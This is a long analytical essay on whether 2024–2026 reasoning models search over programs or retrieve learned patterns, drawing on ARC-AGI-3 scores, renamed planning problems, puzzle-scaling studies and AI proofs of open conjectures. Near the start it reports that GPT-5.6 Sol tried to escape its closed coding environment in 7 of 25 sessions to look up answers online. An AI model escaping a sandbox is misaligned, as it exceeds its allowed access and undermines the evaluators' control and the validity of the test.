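In August 2026, Berman gave Claude Opus 5 a coding environment, a command for making moves and a log of the game so far, but he didn't ask for simulators or search programs. According to 凤凰网科技's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model wrote 269 programs with about 12,700 lines of code. It wrote code to interpret the grid for all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, search functions for 23 of them and working simulators for 9.

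Opus 5 scored 96.2% this way, for $540 in total. Its official ARC-AGI-3 score was 30.2%, but the public games are easier, so comparing the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of the coding environment. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7% in the same environment and needed about three times as many actions. In 7 of its 25 sessions, it also tried to escape the closed environment to look for answers online, which Opus 5 never did.

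A model that works like this has the reliable interpreter that Chollet thought o3 lacked. It also decides when a program is worth writing. In 9 of the games, the model wrote a new simulator for a task it had to work out by playing, and it could run the simulator and compare the result with what happened in the game.

The design Chollet recommended for general intelligence combines a search over programs with a library that grows from one problem to the next. Opus 5's search functions, however, looked for winning moves rather than better theories of the game, and the news report doesn't give the number of rival theories the model considered. Berman's setup also discarded all the code after each game, so nothing learned in one game could help with the next. Pang's growing library and SOAR's training come closer to Chollet's design because they carry what was learned into later problems, but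 in both the developer set up the search and the model only wrote the programs.

The near-perfect scores also come from public games. On hidden games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness that lets a model carry its own notes forward, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet's objection still applies when a reasoning model answers without running any code.

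## Do the failures look like retrieval of learned patterns?

The failures of reasoning models from 2024 and early 2025 often looked like retrieval. The models did much worse when researchers changed the names in a familiar problem or made it larger, as you would expect if they depended on what they had seen in training. By 2026, the best model in one large test lost only about 6% of its score when names were changed. Models that can't run code still fail at long procedures, but their main difficulty seems to be carrying out the steps. A program search guided by a learned prior would also struggle when problems were reworded or made larger, so these failures are weaker evidence for retrieval than they first appear.

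### Planning problems in disguise

Kambhampati's group gave GPT-4 and o1-preview block-stacking problems from PlanBench, a set of planning tests it introduced in 2022. The ordinary version is called Blocksworld. In the renamed version, Mystery Blocksworld, picking up a block becomes "attack" and putting it down becomes "succumb". The standard problems have 3 to 5 blocks and take 2 to 16 steps to solve.

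Even o1-preview's 52.8% on the renamed version may have been too high, because PlanBench had been public for two years and the model could have seen the new names in training. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) therefore used random strings as names, and the score fell to 37.3%. That version also used a formal planning language instead of English, so the names may not account for the whole drop. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), the group found a similar effect in Logistics, a domain about delivering packages, where o1-preview solved 94% of the ordinary problems and 52% of the renamed ones.

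Valmeekam and colleagues also told GPT-4 how to translate the disguised problems back into ordinary Blocksworld. It still solved only 10% of them, compared with about 35% of the ordinary problems. GPT-4 could translate and could sometimes plan, but it apparently couldn't do one after the other. Chollet described this weakness in models that answer directly, which have the parts but not the program that combines them.

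o1-preview also did worse on larger problems. It solved 23.6% of 110 ordinary problems that had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps, and most of the ones it solved were among the shorter ones.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, isolated the effect of names by renaming a growing share of the words in the same 40 Blocksworld problems. They tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model that isn't a reasoning model. It solved 67.5% with the original names, 47.5% with half of them changed and 40% with all of them changed. It never refused to answer, but it wrote more malformed or rule-breaking actions. Forty problems are too few to say much about the intermediate steps.

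Newer models do far better. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems in eight domains and gave them to models without tools. These problems were much harder than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. The team then replaced every name with a random string. The table shows how many problems each system solved, including a conventional planner that won a 2023 competition and doesn't use the meanings of names:

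| System | Ordinary names | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Corrêa and colleagues examined Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains of thought and found that it consistently recognized four of the eight disguised domains from their structure, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing game Sokoban. It never recognized the other four. If recall explained its score, the disguise should have lowered that score less in the domains it recognized. But it solved 7 fewer problems in both groups, dropping from 104 to 97 in the recognized domains and from 141 to 134 in the others, so recognition made little difference.

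The model also wrote far more reasoning on the disguised problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. That fits the program-search reading, under which a model uses more computation to make up for a problem being unfamiliar, though the model may have used some of those tokens just to keep track of meaningless names.

The model could still have learned its procedures in training rather than invented them, even though they no longer depend much on familiar words. In Blocksworld, it often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up, which is a well-known method that works for any number of blocks.

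### Apple's growing puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) made the most widely reported case that reasoning models fail once problems become hard enough. They suspected that familiar benchmarks overstate the models' ability. Models had scored lower on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although human contestants had scored higher, so the models may have seen the older questions in training.

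The team therefore chose four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two were Blocks World and a game of swapping checkers. The team mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with versions of the same models that answer without long reasoning. Each had 25 attempts at every size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

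On the smallest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, scores began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

Some details look like retrieval. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, its chains of thought got shorter, although it had plenty of tokens left. A search that hasn't found a solution should use its remaining tokens, so this counts against the program-search reading. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that solutions to larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web.

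Another of their findings is harder to explain as retrieval. When they put the solution algorithm for two of the puzzles into the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The algorithm should have helped if the models had been unable to find or remember a method. The result suggests that the models had trouble carrying out a method they already had.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

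Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the collapse was largely a result of the test. At about 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens can hold the full list of moves for only 12 or 13 disks, and some outputs included a statement that the list was being cut off to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models were nearly always correct in a small number of trials. Such a program is a textbook exercise, so the models could have recalled it whole. Lawsen also pointed out that Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, which is impossible.

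Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper to remove the impossible crossings and the largest towers. They replied that the token limit can't explain the collapse, because the first mistake comes much earlier, around the 40th of 255 moves with eight disks. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the token-limit explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still had trouble at around eight disks.

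An abrupt collapse doesn't require any change in how the model reasons, however. Suppose a model makes one mistake in every 150 moves on average, whatever the size of the tower:

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 6 | 63 | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

R1 scored 18.2% with eight disks and collapsed at nine, as in the table. A constant error rate doesn't explain everything. At a constant rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet should have got about equally far with 10 disks and with 12, but it got past 100 moves with 10 and failed before its 50th with 12.

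Shojaee and colleagues object that R1 also collapsed when they made it choose the most probable token every time, so random sampling can't be the cause. But *A model of errors in transformers* attributes the mistakes to attention picking up small amounts of irrelevant text, which would still happen without random sampling. The paper's error curve fitted the accuracy of three models on nearly every task. The exception was plain addition, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers. When the prompt made it follow one fixed procedure, its accuracy fitted the curve. The model may have been using different methods for different lengths, which does look like a collection of remembered procedures.

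The River Crossing results are better evidence against search. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. With four or five pairs and a boat for three, it often failed and used the most tokens. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can come back, and this simple routine repeats until everyone is across. It takes 197 trips for 100 pairs and never separates anyone from their agent. With a boat for three, the pairs have to split up and there is no such easy routine, although five pairs need only 11 trips. Ten people and a boat can be placed on two banks in at most 2,048 ways, so a simple program could try them all almost instantly. Small random errors can't explain why the model could follow a routine for nearly 200 trips but often couldn't find a plan of 11.

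Some of these limits persist in newer models. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles of growing size. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% past a certain size. The table above shows that steady small errors can produce an abrupt fall, though Utsho and colleagues take one as a sign of pattern matching and expect real reasoning to decline gradually.

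Models do much better on deep problems when they can run code. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), frontier models solved about 1% of the deepest circuit problems without tools and 88% with code execution. Models have also become much better at long tasks without tools. In the planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps.

### Small models outside their training data

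Nobody outside the company knows exactly what a commercial model was trained on. Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University avoided this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) by training small transformers from scratch on artificial text.

The models learned to transform short strings of letters and to write out the intermediate results. One operation replaced each letter with the one a fixed distance along the alphabet, and the other rotated the string by one or more positions. For example, shifting each letter of LAMP by 13 gives YNZC, and rotating the result one place to the left gives NZCY.

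The models were almost perfect on the kinds of problem they had trained on. They got almost nothing right on a new combination of the two operations, even after training on the other combinations. They also failed on strings that were longer or shorter than those in training. A little training on the new kind of problem fixed the errors. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought reproduces patterns from the training data, and that its apparent logic is a mirage that disappears outside those patterns.

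The usual objection is that Zhao's models were tiny compared with commercial ones and had seen very little. Two operations can follow each other in only four ways, and a model that practises three of them can learn each as a separate routine, because it gains nothing from learning the parts they share. In the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model practised combinations of many functions and then combined functions it had never seen together. That model was also trained with reinforcement learning, whereas Zhao's models only imitated correct examples. Small size alone can't explain the failure, since the small transformer that Abdulsalam and colleagues trained from scratch found new shortcuts through reinforcement learning.

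Zhao's result is therefore good evidence that imitating a narrow set of examples doesn't teach a model to recombine what it knows. It is much weaker evidence about reasoning models, which are pre-trained on broad data and then trained with reinforcement learning.

### Right grids from the wrong rules

A model can also succeed by retrieving learned patterns. Melanie Mitchell, who studies abstraction in people and machines, raised this possibility in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, written the day after o3 was announced in December 2024. She recalled a neural network that played the video game Breakout very well until researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels. It had apparently learned which action to take for each pattern of pixels, without any general concept of a paddle or a ball.

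The version of o3 that took the test had also trained on 300 of ARC's 400 public training tasks. The rules allowed this, since Chollet published those tasks to show solvers the format and the basic concepts, and each hidden task follows a different rule. But part of the benchmark's appeal for Mitchell was that a solver shouldn't need training on this kind of puzzle. She asked whether o3 would have done as well without that training. Nobody outside OpenAI could say, so the score is weaker evidence of adaptation to unfamiliar tasks than Chollet's announcement suggested.

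A year later, Chollet and colleagues found signs that a newer model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, was very familiar with the benchmark. Their software gives a model each grid as plain numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, Gemini nevertheless wrote "Target is Green (3)" and called 6 magenta, which are the colours ARC uses for those numbers. To make that connection, it must have been trained on a lot of ARC material. Chollet and colleagues believe this familiarity helps with versions 1 and 2, where the hidden tasks resemble the public ones, but they can't tell by how much or whether the companies intended it.

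In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues asked models for the rule as well as the grid, to find out how the models get their answers. They used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles that each test a single concept, such as "inside" or "above". Human judges decided whether each rule was the intended one, a different rule that happened to fit, or wrong.

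In the flip-and-paint puzzle, a different rule also fits. Blue is coded as 1 and red as 2, so "flip left to right and add one to every cell that isn't zero" gives the right answer on both examples and on the test. A person looking at coloured squares would be unlikely to think of this rule.

When the models received the puzzles as text, the best of them matched people's accuracy on the grids. But more of their rules than people's depended on accidental features like this, and they stated the intended rule much less often. When they received the puzzles as images, their accuracy fell sharply, yet they often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' ability to abstract with text and understated it with images. These were 2025 models, and the rules they stated may not be the ones they used.

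A shortcut is still a program, though, and program synthesizers often find shortcuts because they accept any program that fits the examples. The rule test shows that these models favoured different rules than people did, but not whether they recalled those rules or worked them out.

### Why brittleness can't settle the question

Ruis and colleagues found that models' mathematical answers drew on documents showing a method, and rarely on documents containing the answer. This finding fits retrieval and program search equally well. A strong form of retrieval can adapt and combine such methods, and a program search also needs them, as the instructions in its language and the source of its prior.

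Failure on disguised problems doesn't distinguish retrieval from program search either. A good prior can cut a search through ARC-DSL's four-step programs from hundreds of millions of tries to a few hundred. If that prior relied on the functions' names, replacing them with random strings would remove the saving. The system would still be doing a program search, but it would fail on nearly every puzzle it used to solve. A model with a good prior and an unreliable interpreter would likewise fail on long problems, as in the Tower of Hanoi.

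People have similar trouble. In 1985 Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon reported that some disguised versions of the Tower of Hanoi took people up to 16 times as long as others. In a 1982 experiment by Richard Griggs and James Cox, participants had to choose which of four cards to turn over to check whether a rule had been broken. Nearly three quarters chose correctly when the rule was about the legal drinking age, and none did when it was about letters and numbers. Few would conclude from these results that people only retrieve learned patterns. But a person with the key to a disguise and enough paper can translate the problem back, which GPT-4 mostly failed to do.

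Evidence against search itself would have to come from a test where the prior and the interpreter work well. Suppose a model writes the right program for a puzzle once in 50 attempts on average and can run each attempt on the examples. Fifty independent attempts would include a right one about 64% of the time. If the model had room for 50 attempts in a single chain and still succeeded hardly more often than on its first, it wouldn't be searching in any useful sense. Researchers could also alter the result of a check, so that a failed rule appears to pass or a good one appears to fail. If the model's choice of rule didn't change accordingly, its checks wouldn't be guiding a search.

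In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview a rougher test of this kind, using 100 Blocksworld problems with an added requirement that made the goal impossible. It recognized only 27 as impossible, and for 54 it wrote a complete plan, which can't have reached the goal. Either it didn't check those plans or its checks didn't work.

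## What do tasks built to be unfamiliar show?

The strongest models of 2026 can work out the rules of a game without being told them, often in fewer moves than people need. They have also proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Neither recalling stored text nor filling in one learned template can explain these results, but combining familiar procedures could, especially if a model has trained on similar tasks. Results from the games also suggest that the notes a model writes for itself contain only part of what it has worked out.

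### Games without rules or goals

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, all without instructions or a stated goal. ARC Prize tests commercial models on half of the hidden games, called the semi-private set, and uses the other half for its contest. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers kept out letters, numbers, recognizable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". Each game starts with an easy tutorial level, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

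Trial and error scores badly. Outside the tutorials, the designers wanted random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, and a model's score falls with the square of the number of actions it takes. If people need h actions for a level and the model needs a, the level score is (h/a)², up to a maximum of 115%:

| Actions compared with people | Level score |
|---|---|
| Half as many | 115% |
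| The same number | 100% |
| One and a half times as many | 44% |
| Twice as many | 25% |
| Five times as many, where ARC Prize ends the attempt | 4% |

Later levels carry more weight, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the model finished. In a six-level game, a model that fails only the last level gets at most 15/21, or 71%. A model could get an overall score of 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than people, or by playing some games very well and leaving others unfinished, so that score doesn't mean it solved 62.7% of the games.

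### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from the first half of 2026, scored below 1%. In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning state between moves and compacts the conversation when it gets long.

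| Reasoning effort | Visible notes only | Hidden state preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is at least about 36 points at every setting. Unfinished games probably account for much of it. Across the public and semi-private games, ARC Prize counted 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both harnesses. There would be 480 combinations if ARC Prize ran all 80 games at all six settings. Since Astra solved nearly every game when its state was preserved, it must often have failed to finish when its state was not preserved.

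At max effort with its state preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is demanding because it is the median among players who finished the level, which leaves out anyone who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored only 48% on the public games.

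ARC Prize found that frontier models tend either to fail at a game or, once they have inferred how it works, to play it about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even in games they could solve.

A player that uses half as many moves as people can't be testing many theories by acting them out. It must either come up with a good theory early or test its theories against the moves it has already made. We can't tell which from the action count, because ARC-AGI-3's rules don't count thinking as an action. Thinking does add to the cost of a run, and Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. That difference could reflect a good deal of search, or just the cost of running a large model over long transcripts.

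### Where is the working model of the game?

Discarding everything except Astra's notes after each move made a large difference, so the notes did not contain everything it had worked out about a game and are not the whole program. But the Provider Adapter changes two things at once, and it isn't clear which of them Astra needed.

OpenAI had made the same two changes in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI's engineers watched Sol play, it seemed confused. They traced much of this to the official harness, which deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

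The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A 64-by-64 grid takes 4,096 characters, so the conversation could hold at most 42 grids. After a few dozen moves, Sol began to lose the evidence it had used to infer the rules.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, in which the model continues from a summary of the earlier conversation. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI trains its models with both settings on, so the standard harness tests them under conditions they weren't trained for.

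For Sol, the hidden state was private reasoning messages, a chain of thought that OpenAI hides from users. ARC Prize calls Astra's state opaque because outsiders can't see it. Astra is partly a looped model, but some or all of its understanding of a game may have been ordinary text on OpenAI's servers, so the gap between its scores doesn't show that this understanding was in a form nobody could read.

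With reasoning effort set to "none", preserving the state raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7%. There should be little or no private chain of thought to preserve at that setting, so hidden reasoning alone doesn't easily explain the gain. Most likely, Astra kept a better record of the game and could work out the rules from it again, either in its activations or in its visible replies. The run also cost more than the one at max effort, $23,457 against $17,332, so Astra may have taken more turns or written longer replies. ARC Prize doesn't separate these possibilities.

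When Astra had a good record of the game, cutting its reasoning effort from max to none lowered its score by only two points. This counts against the idea that long written searches produced the high scores. Any search Astra needed was either short or didn't depend on a long private chain of thought.

Experiments with a different harness also suggest that the record matters. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a log of every board, action and result that they could search with code. Across three models, agents with the log scored an average of 18 percentage points higher on the public games than the same agents without it. Better tools for searching the log improved scores further, but tools for writing notes added little.

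The log helped most in games where the current board doesn't determine what happens next. In the game g50t, for example, "rewinding" creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path. No single board shows where the ghost will go, and a note such as "ghost repeats my route" doesn't help a model that no longer has a record of the route.

So a model's working understanding of a game is spread over the record of play, its notes, and whatever it reconstructs from them each turn. Models differ in how much their notes can hold. In results ARC Prize announced on 4 December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score with the standard harness, 81.2%, which suggests that notes can hold most of what a model needs if it writes good ones.

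A harness can raise a model's score a great deal, but it can't supply an ability that the model lacks. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its AVO agent system raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, and credits the design of the whole system as well as the model. But Sol, with both of OpenAI's settings on, got only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra got a nearly perfect score on the harder hidden ones. When ARC Prize tried a harness built by outside researchers on Claude Opus 4.6 early in the year, the score on one game rose from 0% to 97.1%, while the score on another stayed at 0%.

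### A notation for one game

Astra's visible notes are incomplete, but they are the clearest view outsiders have of how it represents a game. It wrote them in a shorthand that it made up as it played. In the game s5i5, the player clicks on controls that rotate a hub and change the lengths of coloured mechanisms. One of Astra's notes reads `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)`. ARC Prize explains that it maps operations to the places on the grid where the controls are:

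| Symbols | Probable meaning |
|---|---|
| `9` and `14` | The mechanisms drawn in colours 9 and 14 |
| `−` and `+` | Make the mechanism shorter or longer |
| `rotate` | Turn the hub |
| `=(39,4)` | To do this, click 39 cells across and 4 down |

Another note begins `L8: hub q2`, meaning that Astra is on level 8 and the hub is in the position Astra has labelled q2. Then comes a plan, `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, which is to lengthen the colour-8 mechanism to 3, pull the colour-10 mechanism back to 2, and then shorten the colour-8 mechanism to 1.

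Together, these notes contain a set of operations, a current state and an ordered list of instructions, which is most of what you need for a program. The list of controls is a general rule that holds for any position of the mechanisms, while the plan works from only one. In the flip-and-paint puzzle, the designer of the search supplied the five instructions in advance, but Astra had to discover the operations before it could write a plan, so it was building the language as well as the program.

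Astra had to discover the content of its notes, but the form of the notation isn't new. Programmers use equals signs and semicolons in much the same way, and Astra has read a great deal of code. ARC Prize has seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's unusually precise and dense.

The notes may not determine the moves, even though they look like instructions. A researcher could test this by changing `(39,4)` to the position of a different control and seeing whether Astra then clicks there.

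### Solvers written during play

ARC Prize also ran Astra in the PRO-LONG harness, where it could execute code. For each game, it wrote programs that read the board, kept track of its state and searched for plans. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote `maze_solver.py` to find routes. It then added the rules of combat in `combat_solver.py` and the movements of the patrols in `patrol_solver.py`. A fourth program, `sync_state.py`, compared predictions with what happened on the board.

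This is closer to Chollet's recommended design than anything in Astra's notes. Astra had an exact interpreter, a way to check its predictions, and a small library that grew as the game introduced new mechanics. Other frontier models do this too. Fox and colleagues describe Claude Fable 5 writing a script for s5i5 that replayed every recorded action through its own simulator, then revising a rule that had led to wrong predictions, much as the Schema harness requires.

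A revision like that is good evidence of search, because the model changed its rule when a test failed. But ARC Prize cautions that these runs measure the model and its tools together, and its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

The games s5i5 and tu93 are public and have been online since March. Prior exposure can't explain Astra's high scores on the hidden games, but the best-described examples of its methods come from games it could have seen.

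### Worked out on the spot, or trained for?

The obvious explanation for Astra's scores is that it infers the rules of each game as it plays, since it can't recall where the controls are in a game that has never been published. But it may instead have practised on many similar games and learned how such games tend to work.

The foundation already suspected this with versions 1 and 2, because Gemini 3 had used ARC's colour names unprompted. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how it could happen. A company could have a model generate and solve new puzzles in the same style, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the successful reasoning. Millions of such puzzles could cover the space so densely that the model would need little or no adaptation to solve a hidden one.

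For version 3, ARC Prize gave the hidden games mostly different mechanics from the public ones. It also tested the games for overlap by comparing the programs that solve them. It counted two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions put end to end.

Under that rule, two games can share more than half of their solutions and still pass. Suppose each game takes 100 lines to solve, and 60 of those lines are the same. A joint program needs the 60 shared lines plus 40 for each game, or 140 in total. That is only 30% shorter than two separate programs totaling 200 lines, so both games pass. A model that had learned the shared 60 lines elsewhere would have only 40 left to work out for each game.

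The rule also compares only solutions, so a model could still learn a general way of finding them from practice games whose mechanics never appear in the test. For example, trying each control once, noting what moved, and looking for something that resembles a goal is a sensible way to start almost any of these games.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained Astra on imitations of ARC-AGI-3, but this is only weak evidence that it didn't, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data. Its July post shows that its staff had studied the benchmark closely a few weeks before Astra came out. Chollet had expected a frontier model to saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, depending on how directly companies targeted it, and Astra took less than six months. But targeting can't account for the whole advance, because Astra also improved sharply on tasks unrelated to these games, such as Subramani's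 chains of factual questions.

The two explanations could both be true. Practice could have taught Astra how to explore, which kinds of rules are likely and how to keep useful notes, but Astra would still have to find the rules of each new game. In terms of program search, it would be combining a prior learned in training with evidence gathered during play.

The 2026 ARC Prize contests show what specialized systems can do. Entries must run without internet access, so contestants can't use Astra or Claude, and winners must publish their methods. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that Chen's score came from hidden puzzles. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%.

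According to ARC Prize, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. The model is tiny compared with typical language models, so its score can hardly come from broad knowledge of the world. A system can therefore score high on unfamiliar puzzles while being good at very little else. The winning methods are public, so researchers can examine how much preparation went into them, which they can't do for Astra.

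### Marcus on symbolic world models

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, which are explicit descriptions of objects and rules that a system can manipulate. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and uses them. He wrote that nobody knows how robust this ability is, and called that the key question. He expected Astra to do best where answers can be checked and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. He complained that OpenAI had disclosed too little about how the system works, and described his reaction as very tentative.

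If Marcus is right about the symbols, that supports much of Chollet's claim, because a symbolic model of a game is something like a program and Astra had to assemble a new one for each game. But his evidence is ARC Prize's account of the notes. Astra played far worse when it could keep only the notes, so the symbols may summarize an understanding that is mostly stored elsewhere.

Astra passed one fairly demanding test of robustness. Later levels add complications to earlier ones, and Astra beat the human baseline on nearly all of them, so it could evidently extend its models of the games. The games are less demanding in other ways, though. ARC Prize acknowledges that their mechanics are deterministic and their goals fixed. An action that worked once in a given situation will work again, so a single observation can establish a rule.

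NetHack, an old dungeon game, generates a new dungeon for each run, takes thousands of moves and ends for good when the player dies. Its rules are well documented online, so a system that depended on recall should do better on it than on ARC-AGI-3. Yet the best run by Fox and colleagues' agents scored 25.7%, or 40.8% when an agent could play the same dungeon up to five times and keep its log. The scores aren't on the same scale as ARC-AGI-3's, since 100% in NetHack means winning a game that most people never win. But they suggest that familiarity matters less than length, chance and hidden information, at least for the models that came before Astra.

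### Open problems in mathematics

Puzzle designers know the answer and make sure that people can find it. An open conjecture has no known answer to include in the training data. OpenAI lists the cycle double cover conjecture among the problems that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved, and the conjecture's statement is simple enough to show what a proof rules out.

A graph is a set of points joined by edges, and a bridge is an edge whose removal would cut off part of the graph. The conjecture is that in any graph with no bridge, you can choose a collection of closed loops so that every edge lies on exactly two of them. For example, the corners and edges of a cube form a graph with no bridge. The boundaries of its six faces give the loops, since each of the 12 edges borders exactly two faces.

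A standard method works for many graphs. Suppose three edges meet at every point, and you can colour the edges red, blue and green so that each point has one of each colour. The red and blue edges then form closed loops, because a path that arrives at a point along a red edge can always leave along the blue one. So do the blue and green edges, and the red and green edges. Each colour is in two of these three pairs, so the loops cover every edge twice.

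This is a template in the same sense as the one for ax + b = c. It fails on the Petersen graph, which has ten points, because no such colouring exists. The Petersen graph still has a double cover, but you need another way to find it. Graphs that can't be coloured like this kept the conjecture open, so a model that could only fill in the template would have made no progress on the hard part.

A proof of the conjecture therefore rules out recall of text and use of this one template, but it doesn't rule out a new combination of known methods. An expert in the field has to compare the proof with the earlier literature step by step to find out how much of it is recombination.

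A finished proof also doesn't show how many attempts came before it. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the proof on each attempt, 50,000 attempts would produce at least one success more than 99% of the time. The proof would look the same as one found on the first try. OpenAI's rewritten summary of the reasoning behind the unit distance proof can't be used to count abandoned ideas, and the company's July post mentions the cycle double cover result without describing the attempts behind it.

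The number of attempts affects how much of the search can be attributed to the model. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 tries, something else, such as a mathematician, a second model or a proof checker, has to recognize the one good proof. A model that usually succeeds in a single chain has to reject most of its bad ideas itself. Only the second case would show the kind of search that Chollet attributed to o3.

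ARC Prize's December announcement says that frontier AI can exhaustively work through open problems once someone has formalised them. Its examples are OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves under an outside force, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, by Levent Alpöge working with Claude. Software can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so the search has an exact evaluator.

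Working exhaustively through a formalised problem is search by any definition, but the model may be supplying good guesses while software rejects the bad ones. A human mathematician also took part in the Riemann proof, so without a record of who proposed what, you can't use the result to measure what Claude finds alone.

ARC Prize thinks these proofs and success at ARC-AGI-3 draw on the same abilities: acquiring goals, planning, remembering and exploring. It is designing its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, around what it calls the invention gap, with tasks that need new ideas, so it evidently doesn't regard the 2026 results as proof of invention. The strongest version of retrieval, in which a model combines familiar procedures in ways nobody has tried, is still compatible with both the games and the theorems.

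## Has the missing ingredient for general intelligence arrived?

One missing ingredient has probably arrived. Reasoning models can combine what they know in new ways while they work on an unfamiliar task, and Chollet had called the lack of this ability the basic limitation of language models. Other ingredients may still be missing. In 2026, AI agents still retained little from one job to the next, cost far more than people on some unfamiliar tasks, and did badly at research questions whose answers no program can check. We can't tell from how a chain of thought works whether these problems need another new idea or only more engineering.

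### From mechanism to forecast

Anyone who uses Chollet's account of o3 to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close needs three premises:

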